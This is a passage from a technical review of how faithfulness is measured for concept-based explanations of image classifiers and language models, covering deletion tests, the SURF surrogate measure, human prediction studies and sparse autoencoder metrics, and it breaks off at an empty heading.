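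Many units were active far more often than this procedure selected them. In one class, a unit was active in 78.1% of the photographs but selected in only 10.0%. But the definitions exaggerate this gap. A unit counted as active if it was at least as strong as in the weakest case where the procedure had selected it, which is a low threshold. The procedure also stopped as soon as the prediction returned, so it left out units that contributed to the score but came slightly later in the order.

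Tests on individual parts can also show where a classifier gets the evidence it attributes to a part. In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) examined vision transformers designed to explain their classifications by reporting how much evidence each part of a bird supplied. When they replaced a part's pixels with the average colour, a blur or noise, five such classifiers still attributed 62% to 108% as much evidence to that part as before.

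The cause is self-attention, which mixes information between patches in a transformer. The researchers built a classifier, IsoPartFormer, that encodes each part separately, and only 6% to 19% remained in that model. That remainder must come from the replacement pixels, since no other part could affect the result.

The ordinary deletion test barely revealed this problem. When Tomczyk and colleagues removed parts in order of claimed importance, that order beat a random one by 12.0 points for PDiscoFormer, one of the five classifiers, and by 15.7 points for IsoPartFormer. But the rank correlation between a part's claimed contribution and the effect of removing it was 0.34 for PDiscoFormer and 0.94 for IsoPartFormer.

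### Can people match the concepts?

In a study of HU-MCD, Grobrügge and colleagues showed 41 people photographs with one region highlighted and asked which of five concepts the region belonged to. Ten example segments illustrated each concept. Participants also marked the concepts they could recognise and described them in one or two words. Elisha and colleagues repeated the study with 58 people, using ConEx instead.

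| Measure | HU-MCD's study: ACE, MCD, HU-MCD | ConEx's study: ACE, MCD, ConEx |
|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 42.9%, 31.2%, 70.2% | 58.5%, 34.3%, 72.1% |
| Recognisable concepts | 45.7%, 50.3%, 67.1% | 49.5%, 62.3%, 70.5% |
| Similarity of descriptions, same concept | 0.39, 0.41, 0.49 | 0.41, 0.47, 0.52 |
| Similarity of descriptions, different concepts | 0.29, 0.38, 0.28 | 0.34, 0.39, 0.28 |

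In both studies, people matched ACE's concepts more often than MCD's, although MCD does better on C-Deletion. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that MCD's concepts for a class look much alike, so people can recognise each one but can't tell them apart. This fits the results of HU-MCD's study, where descriptions of two different MCD concepts were almost as similar (0.38) as two people's descriptions of the same concept (0.41).

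C-Deletion does not penalize concepts that look alike. If MCD divides a golden retriever into three patches of similar fur and removes them in the right order, accuracy falls steeply, but a person looking at the patches learns little about what distinguishes them.

The size of ACE's advantage over MCD is uncertain. The two papers report almost the same p-value for it, 0.029 and 0.028, but the gap was 12 points in the smaller study and 24 points in the larger one. If the answers were similarly spread, the larger gap should have produced a much smaller p-value. When Grobrügge and colleagues counted only recognisable concepts that a participant had described differently from the others, ACE and MCD both scored about 38%, compared with 61% for HU-MCD.

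The pixel deletion scores and the participants' results both favored ACE over MCD. This is weak evidence for pixel deletion, because the participants never saw the heatmaps it scored, which came from ConEx's pipeline. The matching task also doesn't involve the network's predictions, so someone could match every region correctly without learning anything about how the network classifies birds.

### Can people predict the network?

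A better test of understanding is to ask people to predict the network's answers on new photographs, as in the evaluation of CRAFT. Geng and colleagues did this with 465 participants and scored each group relative to people who had seen no explanations, so a score of 1 means no benefit. ACE scored 1.01 for huskies and wolves, 0.96 for otters and beavers, and about 0.93 for two species of fox. People find ACE's concepts coherent, but seeing them didn't help people predict the network's answers. VisionLogic's explanations scored higher than those of ACE and CRAFT on all three tasks, with a statistically significant difference on two.

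Tomczyk and colleagues are among the few to report both deletion scores and people's predictions for the same methods. In their pilot study, 33 participants saw a bird photograph with four explanations, each for a different species, and picked the explanation they thought showed the true species. The last column of the table shows how often their choice matched the classifier's prediction. Guessing would match it 25% of the time.

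| Classifier | Deletion gain over random order | Insertion gain over random order | People's choice matched the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoViT | 2.9 | 2.0 | 46.5% |
| PDiscoFormer | 12.0 | 10.4 | 33.3% |
| IsoPartFormer | 15.7 | 16.7 | 51.5% |

IsoPartFormer was best on every measure, but PDiscoFormer had much better deletion and insertion scores than ProtoViT and was harder to predict. Three classifiers with 99 answers each are too few to establish a general relationship. IsoPartFormer's explanations gave percentages for each part while PDiscoFormer's used a coloured heatmap, and this difference in format could account for some of the gap. In another task, where people judged whether a prediction was correct, they did best with an ordinary Grad-CAM heatmap, with a balanced accuracy of 64.6% compared with 53.4% for IsoPartFormer.

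Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided such differences in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by directly controlling how correct the explanations were. They showed 200 people curves that contained either a peak or a valley among random fluctuations, and a simulated AI classified each curve by that feature. A heatmap marked the stretch that decided the classification, but for some groups the researchers shifted the heatmap so that it only partly overlapped that stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted the AI's answer for 20 more.

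| Overlap with the correct stretch | Accuracy of people's predictions | People who named the right pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so people learned very little once the overlap fell to 70%, and lowering it further made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Overlap is not a deletion score, and no real network was involved, so we can't use the thresholds to judge how large a difference in deletion scores would matter to people.

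The last column is more relevant to concepts. Even with perfectly correct heatmaps, only 14 of 51 people could name the pattern the AI used. The heatmaps showed them where to look, but they had to work out for themselves that peaks and valleys mattered. An explanation that named the peak might have helped, but the study didn't include one.

Baer and colleagues also review three earlier studies that compared heatmap methods' scores with people's performance on images, and none found a clear link. In one study, people predicted the network's output less accurately on some datasets when they saw explanations from methods with better scores, possibly because those explanations were also more complicated. Replacing the participants with language models could make such studies cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the models can answer without using the explanations.

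### What concept tests leave out

A concept-space test doesn't check whether a concept is present in the photograph or located where its name suggests. Aysel, Cai and Prugel-Bennett (2025), in *Concept-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, studied concept bottleneck models built on pretrained networks, with a linear layer between the concept scores and the class. They ranked the concepts by contribution and compared the top ones with human annotations of bird photographs. Even the most important concepts were often absent from the photograph. When a concept was present, its heatmap often covered the whole bird or the wrong part of it. Aysel et al. attributed this partly to the network's difficulty in separating concepts that tend to occur together.

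C-Deletion would not expose these errors. With a linear layer, ranking concepts by their contributions gives the best possible C-Deletion score, so an explanation could get that score while naming a red crown on a bird that has none. A pixel test could at least penalise a heatmap for highlighting the wrong place. Geng and colleagues check the location by blurring a region and accepting it only if the unit they are trying to explain falls below its threshold.

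Concept tests also lose detail smaller than their concepts. Tomczyk and colleagues found that when IsoPartFormer divided birds into two to five parts, its explanations referred to regions such as the front and back of the bird instead of its head, wings and breast. Accuracy was slightly higher with these large parts, at 92.3% for two parts compared with 90.9% for twelve, because small parts carry less information on their own.

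A concept test can only remove concepts on its list, so it misses any others the network uses. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found that their network used concepts such as a ship's mast, which was missing from the part annotations they checked, so a list based on those annotations would have left it out.

Pixel tests can sometimes detect such gaps because they rank the whole image. When Elisha and colleagues filtered ConEx's concepts more strictly, leaving 1,022 of several thousand, the pixel insertion score fell from about 59 to 57.4 and the deletion score worsened from about 8.5 to 10.6. They think the filter removed concepts that mattered. A more lenient filter also worsened both scores, which they attribute to noisy concepts. In concept space, the reconstruction gap can show that something is missing without identifying it.

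Removing a concept doesn't test how an object's parts fit together. If a method averages each coefficient over the image, a hornbill with its beak attached to its tail could have the same coefficients as an intact one. The network failed to recognise many of ACE's stitched images, perhaps partly because the parts weren't in their normal arrangement.

Tomczyk and colleagues extended IsoPartFormer with a term for every pair of parts. This raised accuracy by 0.8 points overall and by 2.9 points on the quarter of photographs where single parts were most ambiguous. But accuracy on birds stayed at 91.8% when they stopped the two parts of each pair from exchanging information inside the network. IsoPartFormer also measures positions within each part from that part's own centre, so the pair terms capture which parts appear together rather than how they are arranged.

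## Do the scores measure faithfulness?

Every deletion test is based on the assumption that removing what an explanation ranks highest is a fair way to check the explanation, which Kumar and Ahuja reject. They call an explanation completely faithful if a surrogate can use it to compute the network's output for every possible input, and they argue that deletion scores don't measure how close an explanation comes to that. *FACE*, which relies on deletion, uses a looser definition: an explanation is faithful if the concepts it highlights are the ones the network uses. Much of the dispute over deletion comes from this difference in definitions.

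### The case against deleting concepts

Kumar and Ahuja classify deletion tests by where they remove a concept, how they remove it, and what they record afterwards.

| Method | Where the test deletes | How it deletes | What it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | pixels | grey fill | accuracy |
| MCD | pixels | inpainting | accuracy |
| HU-MCD | pixels | masking | accuracy |
| CDISCO, first test | pixels | grey fill | number of classes that lose over 80% of their accuracy |
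| CDISCO, second test | network weights | zero | accuracy |
| CRAFT | concept coefficients | zero | class logit |

CDISCO, a method by Mara Graziani and colleagues, finds concepts with a singular value decomposition. Its second test is the only one of the six that changes the network itself. The six tests all differ, so readers can't compare scores from different tests.

Kumar and Ahuja have two further objections. One is that a baseline such as zero may not remove a concept completely and may also alter the others. Suppose "yellow beak" has the vector (1, 0, 1), "curved bill" has the vector (1, 1, 0), and a photograph contains two units of each, so its activations are (4, 2, 2). With the class weights from the earlier example, (2, 0.1, 1), the hornbill score is 10.2. The table compares two ways of deleting "yellow beak".

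| Deletion | Activations | Amount along "yellow beak" | Amount along "curved bill" | Hornbill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2, 2) | 3 | 3 | 10.2 |
| Set the coefficient to zero | (2, 2, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4.2 |
| Remove everything along the direction | (1, 2, −1) | 0 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

The directions for "yellow beak" and "curved bill" overlap, so setting the "yellow beak" coefficient to zero leaves some of that concept behind. Removing everything along the "yellow beak" direction leaves none of it, but removes more of "curved bill". The score drops by 6 in one case and 9 in the other.

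The remaining objection is that deletion can produce activations unlike any from a real image, and a nonlinear network may respond to them unpredictably. The −1 in the last row is an example, because the layer before a ResNet50's head never outputs a negative number.

The published paper supports both objections with reasoning and citations of work on heatmaps. In an earlier version, *Towards Spatially-Aware and Optimally Faithful Concept-Based Explanations*, Kumar, Dalal and Ahuja (2025) also tested them. They took one photograph of a face and deleted 12 concepts in a fixed order, using several deletion methods. With concepts from K-means, the probability of "face" fell fastest when they replaced a concept's activations with zeros, and more slowly when they used average activations. With NMF and PCA, the two methods in the table above gave clearly different curves.

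This shows that the score depends on how the test deletes, but one photograph can't show whether deleting differently would change which explanation scores best. Kumar and colleagues reply that it should be possible to measure the faithfulness of a single explanation without comparing it with others. They add that researchers could design an explanation method to do well under one kind of deletion.

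To address the other objection, they deleted ten concepts from an intermediate layer and used an automatic detector to count unusual activations. The count rose for K-means and NMF, although for NMF the large rise began only after the seventh deletion. It stayed at zero for PCA, whose reconstructions always include the average activation. The detector classified an all-zero layer as normal, which casts some doubt on its reliability.

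*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) points out that tests inside the network are also weak because the intervention and the explanation share parameters. If an extraction method has found the wrong direction for "yellow", C-Deletion removes that wrong direction. The paper's own test instead regenerates the input and compares the result with that of deleting an equal number of items at random.

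### Computing the output from the explanation

Surrogate measures avoid these problems because they compare the surrogate's output with the network's, without changing the image or its activations. Two such measures came before Kumar and Ahuja's.

Zhang and colleagues, who introduced ICE, rebuild the activations from the concepts and run the head on them. They report how often the predicted class stays the same, and also the relative error in the logit of the true class t,

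average of |yₜ − ŷₜ| / |yₜ|,

where y is the network's logit and ŷ the surrogate's.

ConceptSHAP, by Chih-Kuan Yeh and colleagues, trains a small neural network to turn the concept coefficients back into activations before running the head. Its score compares the surrogate's accuracy with the original network's, after subtracting the accuracy of random guessing from both:

(surrogate accuracy − chance) / (network accuracy − chance).

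Kumar and Ahuja object that neither measure uses the concept importances, so an explanation could report false importances without lowering its score. Both measures also check only the true or predicted class. Finally, they argue that a surrogate should be simple, because it stands in for the mental arithmetic a reader does to get from the explanation to the prediction, and a reader can't be expected to rebuild 2,048 activations.

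Their own measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance and adds up the results. For class i with K concepts,

ŷᵢ = αᵢ₁uᵢ₁ + αᵢ₂uᵢ₂ + … + αᵢ_K uᵢ_K,

where u is the coefficient and α the importance. The surrogate also adds the constant term from the network's last layer. It does this for every class, using that class's own concepts, and measures two errors over N images and C classes:

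logit error = Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ| / (N × C)

probability error = Σ |pᵢ − p̂ᵢ| / (2N).

Both sums run over all images and classes, and p and p̂ are the probabilities computed from y and ŷ. The probability error is the share of probability that would have to move between classes to make the surrogate agree with the network.

In the earlier example of the reconstruction gap, the concepts missed 1.0 of the hornbill score and none of the toucan score. If these are the only classes, the logit error is (1.0 + 0) / 2 = 0.5. The probability of "hornbill" falls from 0.57 to 0.33, so the probability error is 0.24.

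Kumar and Ahuja use both the logit error and the probability error because either can be low despite a problem. With 100 classes, a large mistake about the predicted class hardly changes the average logit error. The probability error is mostly unaffected by mistakes about classes to which the network assigns a low probability.

The earlier version of the measure also took account of where concepts lie in the image. Kumar and colleagues objected that existing measures treat an explanation as an unordered bag of concepts, although a network may expect a concept in a particular place. Their surrogate was

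ŷᵢ = Σ αᵢₖ (hⱼ·vᵢₖ) sᵢₖⱼ,

summed over concepts k and locations j. Here hⱼ stands for the activations at location j, and sᵢₖⱼ is the share of concept k's weight at that location, so the shares for each concept add up to 1. To test it, they removed the step in a ResNet50 that averages activations over the image. For PCA's concepts, fitting the importances gave a probability error of 0.216, and fitting the locations as well reduced it to 0.055. Most current networks do average over the image before the last layer, so location can't affect the output from there on. The published version leaves this part out.

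### The randomization check

To test the measures, Kumar and Ahuja constructed explanations whose order of quality they knew. They used a ResNet50 they had further trained on Caltech-101, a collection of photographs of 101 kinds of object.

The best explanation consists of the network's own last layer. Each class has a weight vector, whose direction is the class's only concept and whose length is that concept's importance. A second explanation keeps these concepts but gives them random importances between 0 and 1, and a third has both random concepts and random importances. A good measure should give the first a perfect score and the others progressively worse ones.

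Each table cell gives the share of images for which the surrogate and the network predicted the same class, followed by the probability error. Both are averages over ten runs.

| Measure | True weights | Random importances | Fully random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 100%, 0.000 | 97.5%, 0.862 | 1.3%, 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 3.3%, 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 9.0%, 0.865 | 9.0%, 0.865 | 97.6%, 0.125 |

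ICE's measure fails in the middle column because it doesn't use importances. It was designed to show how well the concepts preserve the network's output, and it does distinguish the true concepts from random ones.

ConceptSHAP's measure gives its best result to the fully random explanation. Its surrogate has about a million parameters, apparently enough to learn to recognise the class from random directions, which still carry some information about the activations. The surrogate's poor result with the true weights must come from the training, because a perfect solution exists, in which it multiplies each coefficient by a fixed list of activations chosen to give every class the right score. When Kumar and Ahuja trained the surrogate to match the logits instead, it did badly on all three explanations.

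Only SURF passes, but its middle result shows how strongly it depends on scale. With random importances, the logit of the true class was off by 83% on average, which suggests that the surrogate's scores had shrunk to about a sixth of their proper size. Shrinking every score equally keeps the same class on top but flattens the probabilities. For example, a class that leads each of 100 others by 6.8 points has a probability of 0.90, but with a sixth of that lead its probability is 0.03. The difference, 0.87, is almost exactly the probability error SURF reported. Most of the error therefore probably came from importances that were too small overall rather than wrong relative to one another.

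### Seven methods under SURF

Kumar and Ahuja then applied SURF to seven concept methods, with five concepts per class. The last row repeats the fully random explanation from the check, which used the same network and dataset.

| Method | Logit error | Probability error | Same class as the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDISCO | 3.40 | 0.932 | 0.2% |
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 | 90.6% |
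| ConceptSHAP | 3.28 | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| MCD | 2.60 | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| HU-MCD | 1.97 | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| Fully random | 3.17 | 0.883 | 1.3% |

Even for the sparse autoencoder, a fifth of the probability would have to move to match the network's predictions. Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful.

That conclusion needs care because both of CRAFT's errors are about the same as those of a fully random explanation, yet its surrogate predicted the same class as the network for 90.6% of the images, compared with 1.3% for the random one. CRAFT's concepts and importances therefore contain information that the two errors don't measure.

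The likely reason is a mismatch of scale. According to Kumar and Ahuja's supplement, CRAFT's importances were Sobol indices, which are shares of variance and range from 0 to 1. SURF multiplies these indices by the coefficients as if they were points of class score per unit of concept. In the first hornbill example, the coefficients were 2 for "yellow beak" and 3 for "foliage", and the class score was 6.3. The table shows what SURF's surrogate would compute from four kinds of importance score.

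| Importance score | Beak | Foliage | Surrogate's hornbill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3 | 0.1 | 6.3 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 0.3 | 12.9 |
| Sobol index | 0.998 | 0.002 | 2.0 |
| TCAV | 1 | 1 | 5.0 |

Only the gradient gives the right answer. Gradient times input gives each contribution correctly, but the surrogate then multiplies it by the coefficient again. Converting the units would fix this, but SURF as defined doesn't include that step.

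The benchmark treats the methods unequally in this respect. For MCD and HU-MCD, Kumar and Ahuja computed the importances from the weights of the last layer, so they are in the right units. The supplement doesn't describe an importance score for the sparse autoencoder. Some of the gap between these methods and CRAFT may therefore come from the importances rather than the concepts.

The earlier version supports this explanation. Kumar and colleagues kept each method's concepts but fitted new importances to the network's outputs. On the ResNet50 without averaging, ICE's logit error fell from 359.0 to 0.81 and its probability error from 0.977 to 0.308. They concluded that existing methods may find faithful concepts but give them inadequate importances. On an ordinary ResNet50 with one concept per class, the same procedure cut CRAFT's logit error from 3.18 to 0.67 but raised its probability error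 from 0.231 to 0.851, so an explanation can also improve on one of SURF's two errors while getting worse on the other.

Kumar and Ahuja give a different reason for the poor results. Most of the methods find a class's concepts using only images of that class. SURF then uses the toucan concepts to compute the toucan score of a hornbill photograph, which is unlike the images those concepts were fitted to. CRAFT is also limited because its coefficients and Sobol indices are never negative, so its surrogate can't represent evidence against a class. In the networks Kumar and colleagues examined, about half or more of each class's weights were negative.

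This criticism is fair if such concepts are meant to describe the whole classifier. But someone asking why a photograph scored high for "hornbill" may not need to know why it scored low for "espresso".

The sparse autoencoder avoids the problem because it learns one set of 505 concepts from images of all 101 classes. That is the same total as five per class, but every class score can draw on the whole set. The autoencoder didn't have the best results in every comparison. When a network predicted facial attributes, MCD had a lower logit error than the autoencoder (2.83 against 3.16) and matched more of the network's answers (96.6% against 81.9%). On the older VGG11 network, the autoencoder had the lowest errors but matched the network's class for only 62.4% of the images, compared with 93.7% for ICE.

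### Adding more concepts

Kumar and Ahuja also varied the number of concepts to find the point where adding more stops making an explanation more faithful, since people can keep only a few items in mind. CDISCO, CRAFT, ConceptSHAP and ICE barely improved or became worse on at least one of the errors. The sparse autoencoder improved at first and then fluctuated. Only MCD and HU-MCD improved steadily before levelling off.

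MCD overtook HU-MCD as the number of concepts grew. Kumar and Ahuja present this as qualifying the claim, based on a deletion test, that HU-MCD is more faithful.

The two results are compatible because the tests measure different things. The deletion test measured how fast accuracy fell as HU-MCD's regions were removed from ImageNet photographs, while SURF measures how much of every class score the concepts account for. For MCD and HU-MCD, the error in a class's logit equals the contribution of the complement, which Kumar and Ahuja set to zero because it can't be shown to a reader as a concept. Each added concept is a subspace that takes over part of the complement, whether or not it means anything to a person. The comparison counts concepts rather than dimensions, so MCD could have overtaken HU-MCD just because its subspaces had more dimensions.

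### What deletion can still test

When the head is linear, a deletion test checks exactly the contribution that the explanation assigns to a concept. In the example with overlapping directions, the explanation assigns "yellow beak" its coefficient times the effect of one unit, 2 × 3 = 6. Setting the coefficient to zero lowers the score by 6. Some activation remains along the "yellow beak" direction, but the explanation attributes it to "curved bill".

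Unusual activations are harmless here too, because a linear function adds up its inputs the same way whether or not they are unusual. Kumar and colleagues acknowledged in the earlier version that the problem is "muted" at this layer. The published version omits that remark, although SURF works only at this layer. The objection is much stronger in earlier layers, but SURF cannot replace deletion there, and Kumar and Ahuja leave that extension to future work.

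They also left deletion tests out of the randomization check, and the supplement doesn't include them either. With one concept per class they would have had nothing to rank, but we can work out what would happen with several. In the earlier example with contributions of 3.0, 1.0 and −0.5, the correct ranking has a deletion area of 0.58. Random importances produce a random order, for which the area averages 1.75, so C-Deletion would detect them. But C-Deletion could fail the last step, because the reconstruction gap can give random concepts a low area.

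Deletion can also expose errors that SURF misses. Suppose that in every photograph the coefficient for "foliage" is 1.5 times the coefficient for "yellow beak", because hornbills always sit among leaves. An explanation could then give the beak an importance of 0 and the foliage 2.1. If the beak's coefficient is 2 and the foliage's is 3, the surrogate computes 3 × 2.1 = 6.3, which is the correct score, and it would be correct for all the other photographs too. But deleting the foliage lowers the network's score by only 0.3, not 6.3. SURF misses this error because it uses only the combinations of concepts that occur in real images, and those never separate the foliage from the beak.

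Real surrogates show a similar weakness on unfamiliar images. Kumar and colleagues fitted importances and locations to NMF's concepts on Caltech-101. The surrogate chose the same class as the network for 96.7% of the test images, but for only 71.2% of small grey pictures of clothing.

Part of the dispute remains even if every measure works as intended, because a correct ranking and a full reproduction of the output are different goals. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that measures disagree because an explanation doesn't settle by itself what it claims about the model. They rewrote eight measures in a common mathematical form and sorted them into three groups:

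- Some check whether the importance scores predict how the output changes.
- Some check whether the output depends on the highlighted features.
- Some check whether those features are enough to support the output.

They also prove that measures from different groups can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the choice of measure has to be justified by how people will use the explanation.

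One of their examples is the notice American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the "principal reasons". The notice lists reasons without numbers, so no surrogate could compute a credit score from it. It could still be false if, for instance, it omitted the factor that mattered most.

Shanklin and colleagues discuss heatmaps and selected features, but the same distinction applies to concepts. Listing a hornbill's three most important concepts is a much weaker claim than giving numbers that should add up to the score. SURF is a suitable test of the numbers, and a deletion test can be enough for the list.

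### Training for the score

Any of these measures becomes less informative once researchers optimise for it. ConEx's concept weights, for example, already come from a procedure much like the deletion test. Yoshikawa and Iwata trained the classifier itself to improve its insertion and deletion scores. Ordinary training can't use the sharp cut these scores make between removed and remaining pixels, so they replaced it with a gradual one and added both scores to the usual training objective.

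They compared Grad-CAM's explanations before and after training on 1,000 small photographs. Both scores improved for 57.8% of the images and both worsened for 6.9%. After ordinary fine-tuning, the figures were 34.6% and 11.1%.

Yoshikawa and Iwata also used another measure, sensitivity-n, to check that they hadn't merely trained for the test. It removes random regions of the image and checks whether the contributions the explanation assigns to them match the fall in the classifier's confidence. Scores on this measure also improved. But the training had adapted the classifier to images with missing parts, so a measure that removed nothing would have been a more independent check.

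Someone could also exploit deletion. Kumar and Ahuja cite an attack in which Dylan Slack and colleagues changed how a model behaved on unrealistic inputs, which hid its reliance on undesirable features. A test that depends on such inputs could miss that reliance too.

Surrogate measures carry the same risk. In the earlier version, Kumar and colleagues searched for concepts that minimise the surrogate's logit error and called the result "optimally faithful". The surrogate's probability error on 100 training images was 0.009, but small pixel changes designed to increase the error raised it to 0.388. For NMF with fitted importances and locations, the error rose from 0.084 to 0.712.

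With one concept per class, the search reduced the probability error to 0.005 on an ordinary ResNet50 and 0.000 on a vision transformer. It could do this by recovering the weights of the last layer, which are also the "perfect" explanation in the randomization check. For a hornbill, that explanation is a single concept, the network's own "hornbill" direction, and the reader learns only that the bird looks like a hornbill. Kumar and Ahuja therefore recommend reporting SURF with a separate assessment of whether people can interpret the concepts.

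## Do the tests carry over to language and vision-language models?

A deletion test needs a ranked list of parts, a way to remove them and a model that produces a score. None of these has to involve an image. For a language model, the parts can be words in the text or, as in an image classifier, directions in the activations. The tests therefore carry over quite directly, along with most of their weaknesses.

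### Words in place of pixels

Researchers who work on text often report two numbers, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which Jay DeYoung and colleagues defined in 2020 for a benchmark called ERASER. If p(x) is the probability a classifier gives its predicted class for a text x, and r is the set of words an explanation selects, then

comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone).

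Comprehensiveness corresponds to deletion, and a large value is good because removing the selected words should weaken the prediction. Sufficiency corresponds to insertion, where a small value is good because the selected words alone should restore the prediction almost fully.

Suppose a classifier gives the review "a superb and moving film" a probability of 0.95 of being positive, and the explanation selects "superb". Removing that word lowers the probability only to 0.85, because "moving" remains. Keeping only "superb" gives 0.90. Comprehensiveness is therefore 0.10, which is poor, and sufficiency is 0.05, which is good, the same split as with the two hornbills in one photograph. The baseline problem also returns, because "a and moving film" is ungrammatical and the classifier may react to that.

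### Keeping and removing named concepts

*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Shi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applied both ideas to concepts in a model built on CLIP. The model scores a photograph and each class name on thousands of named concepts, then multiplies the two scores for each concept. The class score is the sum of the five largest products, apart from a rescaling.

The researchers ranked the concepts by these products and either kept only the top few or removed them. As a control, they did the same with concepts chosen at random from those that had contributed positively to the prediction. They report the remaining accuracy, which should be high when the top concepts are kept and low when they are removed. Without any change, accuracy was 81.74% on ImageNet and 76.46% on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species.

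| Dataset and number of concepts | Keep top | Keep random | Remove top | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1 | 47.44% | 18.34% | 59.91% | 74.51% |
| ImageNet, 3 | 79.16% | 54.91% | 12.87% | 47.80% |
| ImageNet, 5 | 81.72% | 76.42% | 3.86% | 22.08% |
| CUB, 1 | 40.36% | 19.21% | 43.16% | 58.79% |
| CUB, 3 | 72.59% | 57.24% | 7.58% | 27.24% |
| CUB, 5 | 76.46% | 75.04% | 2.02% | 8.51% |

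Keeping five concepts is a weak test because the model adds up only five anyway, so its accuracy was almost bound to hold. Five random concepts did nearly as well, because a typical prediction has only about ten candidates and all of them favour the predicted class. The rows for one and three concepts are better evidence that the top-ranked concepts matter most.

Even there, the ranking was almost certain to pass, because the explanation lists the same numbers that the model adds up. The test also doesn't check whether the concepts' names are accurate. To check the names, Shi and colleagues took 60 of the bird concepts and showed GPT-4o the photographs that activated each one most, along with a random group. GPT-4o judged that the concept's name matched 66.67% of the top photographs and 30.83% of the random ones. So the names are informative, but they didn't fit a third of the top photographs.

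In another experiment, the researchers raised the scores of concepts that an object detector had labelled as present. Accuracy rose to 87.06% on ImageNet and 83.16% on CUB. When they shuffled the labels among the concepts, accuracy was 81.08% and 53.54%. They conclude that the benefit depends on the concepts' meanings, but there may be a simpler explanation. For the training photographs, they ran the detector only for concepts associated with the true class. If they labelled the test photographs the same way, the labels partly revealed the true class, and shuffling would have removed that information too.

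### Removing a direction from a language model

In *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2024) asked whether measures of this kind are reliable enough to use inside a language model. They treated every concept as a "virtual neuron", a function that takes the activations h and returns how strongly the concept is present. This definition covers ordinary neurons, CAVs and sparse autoencoder features.

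They changed the activations in two ways. One was to remove the concept by making the smallest change that brings its strength to zero. For a concept with direction v, that gives

h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

This operation turned (4, 2, 2) into (1, 2, −1) when we removed everything along "yellow beak". The other was to move the activations slightly along v and measure how quickly the output changed, much as TCAV does.

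Li and colleagues recorded the effect in four ways: as the change in the model's loss (its penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability), the logit of the actual next word, the logit of the word the model predicted, and the whole distribution over next words, measured by the KL divergence. They skipped the KL divergence for nudges because it was too slow to compute, which left seven measures.

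To test them, they sampled 100 neurons and 100 sparse autoencoder features from Pythia-70M, a small language model, and scored each one on ten batches of text. If a measure is reliable, the batches should agree about which concepts score high. Li and colleagues quantified this agreement with Cronbach's alpha, a statistic from psychological testing:

α = J/(J − 1) × (1 − sum of the batch variances / variance of the total score),

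where J is the number of batches. They required at least 0.9. In the third of the model's six layers, only one of the seven measures failed, the one that combined a nudge with the loss. The table shows the other six in three layers.

| Change and recorded effect | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal, loss | 0.51 | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Removal, KL divergence | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
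| Removal, actual next word | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Removal, predicted word | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Nudge, actual next word | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Nudge, predicted word | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

All four removal measures miss the 0.9 standard in the first layer, although Li and colleagues describe their results as consistent across layers. Using deletion as early as the first layer would require much more text.

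Reliable measures can still disagree. In layer 3, removal measured by the loss had a rank correlation of only 0.35 with removal measured by the predicted word, and 0.13 with a nudge measured by the predicted word. Even a reliable measure gives a low score to a concept that an explanation correctly describes as unimportant, because these measures equate faithfulness with the size of a concept's effect.

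### Counting features and recovering the loss

Much of the later work on language models evaluates whole sparse autoencoders instead of single directions. These have thousands of features, or even a million, of which perhaps 20 to 200 are active for any one token (a word or part of a word). Researchers usually report two numbers. L0 is the average number of active features, so it measures the same thing as the share of zero coefficients. The other is the loss recovered, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define as

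(H* − H₀) / (H − H₀).

H is the language model's normal loss, H* is its loss when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations, and H₀ is its loss when zeros replace them. If these are 2.0, 2.4 and 12, the loss recovered is (2.4 − 12)/(2.0 − 12) = 0.96. The reconstruction still adds 0.4 to the loss, which means that the probability of the correct next token falls by about a third on (geometric) average. The score is high because setting the whole layer to zero adds far more, 10.

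Loss recovered measures the reconstruction gap for all the features together, not whether any one of them is a sensible concept. Adding L0 doesn't solve this because, as Karvonen and colleagues point out, an autoencoder with unlimited features could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature at a time without explaining anything.

Sparsity can even distort the concepts. Every pig is a mammal, so an autoencoder can lower L0 by learning one feature for "pig" and another for "mammal except pig". A pig then activates one feature instead of two. This is called feature absorption. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" may fire on 95% of the words that start with S and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

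*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) showed that sparse autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without learning the correct concepts. The study generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more frequent than others. Four types of autoencoder explained 71% of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, mostly the frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%.

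### Ablating selected features

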